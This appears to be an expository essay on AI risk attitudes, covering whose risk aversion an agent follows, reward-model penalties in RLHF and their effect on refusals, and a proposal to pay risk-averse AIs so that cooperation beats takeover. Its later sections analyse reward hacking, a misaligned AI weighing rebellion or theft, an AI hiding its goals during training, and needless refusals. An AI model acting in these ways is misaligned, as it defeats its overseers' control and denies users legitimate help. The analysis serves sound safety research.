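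If machines follow their users' attitudes to risk, designers have to accept results that are almost certainly worse in total. If machines follow their designers' attitudes, they will make choices that users reject even after reflection, in areas where people used to decide for themselves. Users may also feel responsible for harm they witnessed but couldn't control. Thoma thinks reasonable disagreement about risk is a reason to follow users, perhaps with risk settings they can adjust, but she doesn't settle the matter. She also doubts that designers and users can comfortably share responsibility when a policy can be justified from only one of their perspectives.

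Clatterbuck and colleagues argue that a machine's attitude to risk should depend on what the machine is for. An assistant that writes emails and arranges meetings in someone's name represents her, so it should copy her attitude to risk. Other systems are more like the retirement funds that an employer offers. Experts choose a few portfolios, leaving out any they consider unreasonable, and publish how each has performed. The user then picks one, but nobody calibrates it to her personally. A delivery robot could be either kind of system, depending on whether its owner wants it to carry out her own judgement or just to deliver parcels.

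When nobody knows the user's attitude, Buchak proposes choosing as if she had the most risk-averse attitude within reason. Her example is a driver whose back seatbelts don't work. He needs his passengers' permission to drive them anyway, but he doesn't need their permission to stop and fix the belts, even if that makes them late. Under this rule, the robot that thought ρ might be 0, 0.5 or 0.75 acts on 0.75, if that is reasonable, and delivers the sure 16 instead of taking G. One advantage over the worst-case rule is that it selects a hypothesis by its attitude, without comparing values across scales. But it ignores the posterior, so the robot's choice depends on which attitudes count as reasonable and is the same whether 0.75 has a probability of one third or one in a hundred.

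Clatterbuck and colleagues are not convinced by the asymmetry. An overly cautious adviser deprives a client of gains, and the client has grounds to complain about that too. In a comparison they reproduce from the broker Charles Schwab, a hypothetical $10,000 invested from 1970 to 2014 grew to about $390,000 in a conservative portfolio, with a worst loss of 14%, and to $892,000 in an aggressive one, with a worst loss of 44%. Assuming that the loss matters more than the missed gain is already risk-averse. In lottery experiments they cite, between 56% and 81% of participants were risk-averse, so a somewhat cautious default will suit most people, but these results don't support an extremely cautious one.

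Developers also have their own attitude to risk, because they share legal and moral responsibility for what their systems do and a reckless agent can ruin their reputation. Clatterbuck and colleagues think good alignment should respect that attitude. A company may have a fair reason to make its robot refuse doubtful cargo, but a φ set for that reason measures the company's fear of blame. An engineer who presents that φ as the designer's risk aversion will mislead whoever tries to correct it later.

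### People who wrote no reward

The agent's posterior contains no hypotheses about some of the people who bear the risk. Clatterbuck and colleagues describe a passenger who hates being late. Her car calculates that it is most likely to arrive on time by driving 30 miles per hour over the limit. The car represents her aversion to risk faithfully but shifts the risk onto everyone else on the road.

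Pessimism about the reward wouldn't slow this car if every hypothesis about the passenger gives other drivers no weight, since φ affects the car's choices only where hypotheses disagree. The engineer has to put other drivers' interests into the reward itself or limit what the car may do. Clatterbuck and colleagues favour limits under which the agent follows its user's attitude within a range and refuses to go outside that range.

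Even a reward that counts everyone may miss what people can object to. Thoma gives the case of a harm that must fall on one of two people and is equally bad either way. Expected utility is the same whether the machine always harms the same person or tosses a fair coin, but the coin seems fairer because it gives each person a chance of avoiding the harm. Neither the designer's risk aversion nor caution about her wishes can distinguish the two policies if the hypotheses about the reward depend only on who ends up harmed. The people on the bridge could accept some risk from delivery vans, as they accept it from traffic, but they would want a say in how much, and the designer's answers about parcels don't give them one.

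## Concave rewards and uncertainty penalties in training language models

Developers of language models usually learn a reward function from people's choices, because it is hard to write one for a good answer to an open question. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters compare two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. A separate network, the reward model, learns to predict these picks by scoring answers. The developer then trains the language model to write answers that score well. The scores are a proxy reward, and developers have several ways to make training on them more cautious. Combining these methods can lower an answer's score more than once for the same risk.

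### How a reward model trains a language model

Most reward models use a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. If two answers score r₁ and r₂, a rater picks the first with probability

1 / (1 + e^(r₂ − r₁)).

A rater picks the higher-scoring answer 73% of the time when it leads by 1 point and 95% of the time when it leads by 3 points. Only the difference between scores matters, so adding 5 points to both answers leaves the predicted picks unchanged. The comparisons therefore don't determine where zero is on the scale.

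The developer then trains the language model to maximise

average score − β × (distance from the reference model).

The reference model is usually the language model before this stage, and the distance, called the KL divergence, measures how far training has moved the probabilities of the model's answers. The best solution multiplies each answer's probability under the reference model by e^(r/β) and rescales the results to add up to 1. With β = 1, if one answer's reward is 2 points higher than another's, the ratio of their probabilities grows by a factor of about 7.4.

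A reward model's scores are reliable only for answers like the ones the raters compared, and long training produces answers that score well without being good. Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2025) show this in *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model*, where the answers of a small language model trained with an ordinary reward model improved for about 640 steps and then got worse.

Caution can enter this process in four ways. Raters can mark down answers that might go wrong. The developer can apply a concave function to the scores, subtract a penalty where the reward model's estimate is uncertain, or have the reward model predict a range of scores and train on the low end of it.

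Outcome risk gets into the scores mainly through the raters. An answer is fixed once the model has written it, but a reader may use its advice well or badly. Raters see only the text, so they have to score the gamble rather than its outcome. Their score for a risky answer is more like the delivery designer's utility for route G than a number of parcels. The reward model can't separate the raters' dislike of the gamble from their dislike of the answer, and the learned reward that gave an empty delivery −50 had the same problem.

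### Bending the scores

A common way to train on two reward models, one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness, is to add their scores. In *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models*, Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues (2025) point out that a very helpful but dangerous answer can then get the same total as one that is acceptable on both counts. Their solution draws on the Inada conditions, which economists use to describe how a person's utility depends on how much they have of a good such as bread. The utility curve is increasing and concave, infinitely steep when the person has none and almost flat when their supply is unlimited.

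Their transform replaces a score r with

s(r − τ) if r is at or below τ, and

((r − τ + 1)^(1−γ) − 1) / (1 − γ) if r is above τ.

When γ = 1, the second line becomes ln(r − τ + 1). The threshold τ marks a satisfactory score, and γ sets how quickly further gains lose value above it. Below τ, the slope is always s, so the transform drops the condition that the slope be infinite for someone with nothing.

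Maura-Rivero and colleagues used a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model both as the language model and as the starting point for the reward models. They applied the transform only to harmlessness and tried several settings on validation data, of which s = 2, γ = 1 and τ = 0 worked best. Another language model compared the trained model's answers with those of a model trained on the plain sum. Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues (2026) identify this judge as Gemma 2 27B in a later workshop version. The original experiments also tested the transform with each half removed in turn. Win rates in the table leave out ties.

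| Transform of the harmlessness score | Harmlessness: wins | Harmlessness: ties | Helpfulness: wins | Helpfulness: ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steeper below 0, logarithm above (s = 2, γ = 1) | 75% | 55% | 52% | 19% |
| Logarithm above 0 only (s = 1, γ = 1) | 88% | 82% | 7% | 45% |
| Steeper below 0 only (s = 2, γ = 0) | 65% | 52% | 60% | 16% |

Counting ties, the 75% amounts to winning about 34% of all harmlessness comparisons and losing 11%. With the logarithm alone, helpfulness collapsed, which Maura-Rivero and colleagues attributed to "punting", where the model dodges the question. The formula doesn't predict this collapse, because with s = 1 the transformed harmlessness score never rises faster than the original, which should have weakened the incentive to give up helpfulness for harmlessness.

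One of their other runs makes the main result hard to interpret. They tried transforming the helpfulness score instead, and with one setting (s = 1, γ = 0 and τ = −3) both lines of the formula reduce to r + 3. Adding 3 points to every answer's score doesn't change which answers score higher, or by how much. Yet the model trained this way won 75% of the harmlessness comparisons and 52% of the helpfulness comparisons, the same as the best transform. Adding 5 points gave 47% and 57%, respectively. Gains of this size can evidently come from variation between training runs, or from the way a constant disturbs early learning, so they are weak evidence that concavity helped.

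The transform belongs to the inner layer, since it changes the value of an answer whose score is already known. When training averages the transformed scores, it penalises a model whose answers vary in quality. The transform also penalises an answer that is much better on one criterion than the other, even though this involves no uncertainty. Taking the square root of each trip's parcels favoured evenly loaded trips in the same way. If the developer applies the transform because the raters dislike risk, she counts that dislike twice, since the scores already reflect it.

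A better argument for the transform is that someone has to choose how to trade helpfulness against harmlessness. Raters in these data compared answers on one or the other, so their picks don't show what trade they would accept, and a plain sum also assumes an exchange rate. But then the developer should set the curve by asking people about that trade. The threshold also needs a zero point, which the comparisons don't supply.

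### Subtracting a penalty for uncertainty

Sun and colleagues have the reward model output two numbers for each answer, a mean score μ and a spread σ. They average the Bradley–Terry formula over the possible scores and train on the same comparisons as before. Training narrows the spread when the means put two answers in the right order and widens it when they don't. During reinforcement learning, they replace the score with

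μ − λu,

where u measures the model's uncertainty about the answer and λ sets the size of the penalty.

They wanted u to reflect both inconsistent raters and unfamiliar material, and tested each. When they reversed a growing share of the raters' picks, u rose until half were reversed and then fell, because the reversed picks had become the consistent ones. On material unlike the training data, such as mathematics, legal questions, Chinese and Japanese, u was higher than on ordinary chat. Disagreement among five separately trained reward models, a common measure of ignorance, was about the same on all the material.

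Sun and colleagues count it as a strength that u responds to both. It is a drawback for a developer who wants caution only about her own ignorance, because λu then applies one penalty to two sources of variation, as the pooled planner does. More comparisons would reduce the uncertainty about legal questions, but not where raters really do split evenly.

Another problem is how they calculate u, which is the average overlap between an answer's score distribution and those of other answers. If every spread is 1, an answer has an overlap of 1 with another that has the same mean, but only e^(−2), or about 0.14, with one whose mean is 4 points lower. At λ = 10, the penalty is 10 points for a typical answer and 1.4 for one that scores 4 points above the rest. So the penalty often widens the gap between good and average answers. If two answers have the same mean but one has a spread ten times wider,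 their overlap is 0.45, so the answer with the most uncertain score may receive a smaller penalty than an ordinary one.

The method still did well in training. Sun and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model and had GPT-4o-mini compare its answers with GPT-4o's. Before training, the model won 14.6% of the comparisons.

| Reward used in training | Steps to the best win rate | Best win rate |
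|---|---|---|
| Single reward model | 640 | 49.1% |
| Mean of five models | 896 | 47.0% |
| Lowest of five models | 896 | 50.3% |
| Mean of five minus half their variance | 896 | 47.8% |
| Sun and colleagues, μ − 10u | 960 | 54.7% |

The ensembles delayed the decline but barely changed the peak. With λ = 0, the new method performed like an ordinary reward model. With λ = 50, the language model failed to learn a stable strategy. Using σ itself as the penalty worked less well than using u. Since u also rewards answers for standing out, the improvement may not come from caution alone.

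Other recent reward models make it easier to penalize ignorance by itself. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) represents inconsistency in the preference data with one random variable, and the model's ignorance with random weights in its final layer. *RewardUQ* (2026) gives each score upper and lower bounds that reflect uncertainty from finite training data. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) applies the penalty without further training. The language model writes several answers, and the system returns the one with the highest score after a deduction for uncertainty. In all these designs, a penalty for uncertainty belongs to the outer layer, provided that the uncertainty estimate measures ignorance.

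### Training on the low end of a distribution

The usual penalties look like unrelated rules of thumb. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive several of them from one formula. They assume a reward model that gives a whole distribution of scores for an answer. An imaginary adversary may replace this distribution with a worse one, but pays β times the KL divergence between the two. The adversary's best choice gives low scores more weight, and the answer is then worth

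−β × ln(average of e^(−r/β)).

This is the exponential φ from the two-layer formula, with α = 1/β, converted back into points. A large β gives nearly the mean score, and a very small β gives nearly the lowest possible score. If the scores are normally distributed with mean μ and variance σ², the value is μ − σ²/(2β), where the second term is the familiar variance penalty.

Suppose eight of ten reward models score an answer at 2 and the other two at −2. The mean is 1.2.

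| β | Exact value | Variance penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.06 | 1.06 |
| 1 | −0.46 | −0.22 |
| 0.25 | −1.60 | −4.49 |

At β = 0.25, the variance penalty puts the answer below −2, although none of the ten models scored it that low. Hahami and colleagues point out this flaw but still recommend it for small ensembles, because the finer details of a distribution are hard to estimate. With five models, even the estimate of the variance is uncertain by about 71%.

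They also show that being uncertain doesn't imply being pessimistic. Starting from a Bayesian treatment in which a high reward counts as evidence that an answer is optimal, they get β × ln(average of e^(r/β)). At β = 1 this values the same answer at 1.78, above its mean, so uncertainty now adds a bonus. The plain average, the penalty and the bonus all use the same ten scores, so the developer needs a reason for caution beyond the scores themselves.

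For simplicity, Hahami and colleagues use one β for both the adversary and the distance from the reference model, though they note that the two have different roles. A developer who follows them and lowers β to let training change the model more will also increase the pessimism, for reasons unrelated to what users want. They ran no experiments. They also warn that the variance must reflect the reward model's own uncertainty, which is difficult to achieve with ordinary training data because a rater who is 51% sure and one who is 99% sure produce the same data.

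*Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF* (2024) learns a distribution of reward scores and trains on its lower quantiles. A quantile is the score below which a given share of the distribution falls. Training on the 10th percentile ignores the top nine tenths of the scores. Whether that is caution about the reward depends on why the scores vary.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) attributes variation in a response's scores to hidden context, such as raters who judge by different standards. In one experiment, reward models were trained on a mix of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, without labels showing which was which, and then tested on jailbreaks, prompts designed to get round a model's safety training. The jailbreak rate was 25.1% for an ordinary reward model. For the better of two distributional models, it was 32.1% using the model's average and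 13.4% using the model in a risk-averse way. That model's accuracy on helpfulness stayed at 66.2%, compared with 68.2% for the ordinary model.

That is a useful safeguard, but the variation it penalises is disagreement between standards. Both sets of raters were right about the question they answered, and collecting more comparisons would confirm the split. If both standards matter to the developer, the way to combine them is part of the true reward and belongs in the inner layer. A low quantile combines them by applying the stricter standard. The disagreement becomes reward uncertainty only if the developer believes that one group has misread what she wants and doesn't know which.

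*Pareto-Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* (2024) takes the 10th percentile across a set of candidate reward functions, which is closer to pessimism over a posterior. Candidates generated by one earlier method gave worse results than standard RLHF, even with the low quantile. The paper's own method already had the lowest jailbreak rate before the quantile was applied. The quality of the candidates mattered at least as much as the pessimism, as in the grid experiments with overconfident posteriors.

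### An answer that every rater would accept

This invented example uses the Inada transform with the settings that Maura-Rivero and colleagues chose. A user asks which household chemicals are dangerous to mix, and the model can answer or refuse. All ten raters give the answer 3 points for helpfulness and the refusal 0. For harmlessness, all ten give the refusal 1 point. Eight of them give the answer 0, and two give it −1.5 because someone might misuse it. If asked about both qualities together, the raters would weigh them equally.

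The eight raters value the answer at 3 and the other two value it at 1.5. All ten value the refusal at 1, so they all prefer the answer. The table shows the results of applying the developer's rules. The quantile rule uses the 10th percentile of the harmlessness scores, which is −1.5.

| Rule | Answer | Refusal | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the scores | 3 − 0.3 = 2.7 | 1 | Answer |
| Concave transform only | 3 − 0.6 = 2.4 | ln 2 ≈ 0.69 | Answer |
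| 10th percentile only | 3 − 1.5 = 1.5 | 1 | Answer |
| Both | 3 − 3 = 0 | 0.69 | Refusal |

The two worried raters had already lowered their scores to account for possible misuse. The quantile then applies their penalty as if every rater shared their concern, and the transform doubles it. Each rule looks harmless when the developer tests it alone.

The combination needs two scores to do this. With a single score, an increasing transform can't change which of two options has the higher 10th percentile, because it preserves the order of the percentiles. The transform can still change the choice if the developer blends the 10th percentile with an average.

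None of these studies measured the combined effect on needless refusals. Maura-Rivero and colleagues leave the interaction between their transform and other defences against reward hacking, such as averaging reward models, to future work. The logarithm alone produced a great deal of punting. In two examples from Sun and colleagues, however, the model trained without a penalty refused harmless requests and the one trained with a penalty answered them, though two examples can't establish a rate. A model can exploit a reward model that scores refusals too highly by refusing more often, so a penalty that limits such exploits may reduce refusals. An experimenter could train four models, one for each combination of the two techniques on or off, and count their refusals on harmless prompts.

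### Risk aversion as a safeguard against the AI itself

Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) describes a third source of concavity, unrelated to raters or reward models. It proposes training AIs to be risk-averse about resources they control, such as money and computing power. Such an AI would choose $40 for sure over an even chance of $100 or nothing. This is meant as protection in case the AI turns out to be misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its developers didn't intend.

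A misaligned AI might rebel because it has little to lose, so Forethought suggests paying AIs for cooperating. If the AI values resources in proportion to their quantity and thinks a takeover has an even chance of success, it would take more than half the universe to buy it off. Forethought therefore recommends the utility function 1 − e^(−αw), where w is the AI's wealth in dollars. With α = 0.01, the even chance of $100 is worth about $38 to the AI, so it just prefers the $40. Suppose it thinks that rebellion has a 50% chance of success and that its developers will honour an offer of x dollars with probability 51%. It cooperates if

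0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01x)) > 0.50,

which requires about $394. If the AI discounts future payments at 10% a year, that equals about 10 cents a day.

The curve describes the AI's attitude to risk over its own dollars, not that of the designer, who might be indifferent to risk. The AI would have the same curve even if it knew exactly what everyone wanted, so the curve isn't a response to uncertainty about the reward. Forethought chose an exponential curve because it makes the AI's choices independent of its wealth, so the trainers can tell whether the AI chose correctly without knowing how much it already owns.

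An AI that has learned to refuse gambles might be less useful at work that requires them. Forethought replies that the AI can be paid in a way that gives it a different attitude to risk when it handles the user's money. Most hedge fund traders are risk-averse about their own wealth, but their bonuses encourage them to take more risk with the fund's. This works best when someone can judge the results. Good and bad alignment research are hard to tell apart, so Forethought suggests paying for it later, once people can evaluate it. In the same example, a payment five years away would have to be about $633.

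The proposal can fail if the AI is nearly certain that it would win. Forethought concedes this and hopes to use earlier, less confident AIs to help align later ones. Too much risk aversion may also lead the AI to prefer a small, safe theft to a larger payment that might not arrive. Given a 99% chance of stealing $10 or a 51% chance of earning $394, an AI with α above about 0.07 would steal. Outsiders might also try to bribe an AI that works for small sums. But such an AI cares more about whether an offer is credible than about its size, so a larger bribe can't overcome the advantage of a developer with a record of paying.

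Critics have also argued that a risk-neutral AI might attempt a takeover early and fail, giving people a clear warning, while a cautious one might wait. But the early attempt could succeed. Forethought would rather offer a misaligned AI a modest sum to spend as it likes and learn its goals from what it buys.

The most serious uncertainty is whether risk aversion learned from small gambles would hold for a chance at world domination, which nobody can safely test. Forethought proposes training on prizes below $1,000 and testing on prizes of up to $100,000. It reports that in early experiments, risk aversion carried over substantially but imperfectly from low to astronomically high stakes. This is encouraging for hypothetical choices between gambles, but an AI that conceals its goals during training could also give the desired answers to those hypotheticals.

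Forethought is less confident about its answer to another objection, that an AI's caution about resources can also make it cautious in its work. Suppose an AI cares only about human welfare and can turn resources into welfare at a fixed rate. Its risk aversion about resources makes it risk-averse about welfare too. It might refuse an instruction that would almost certainly do great good but carries a tiny risk of disaster, even if the people giving it think the risk is worth taking. Payments help, because the AI can use them to soften a disaster. If it is 90% sure of receiving and spending its pay even in a disaster, it will accept instructions that raise the risk about tenfold. To accept a thousandfold increase, it would have to be more than 99.9% sure. Forethought therefore advises against combining this kind of risk aversion with a goal of maximising welfare, and prefers AIs that follow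 instructions within limits.

A developer can test for this spread by having the AI make the $40 choice for a user who keeps the money and is risk-neutral about small sums. The gamble averages $50, so the AI should take it for her, even if it would take the $40 for itself. If it takes the $40 in both cases, it is applying its own curve to her money. A much smaller α would reduce that error. At α = 0.000001, the AI is almost risk-neutral about sums of this size and would take the gamble for itself too, but the payment needed to prevent a rebellion rises from $394 to about $3.94 million.
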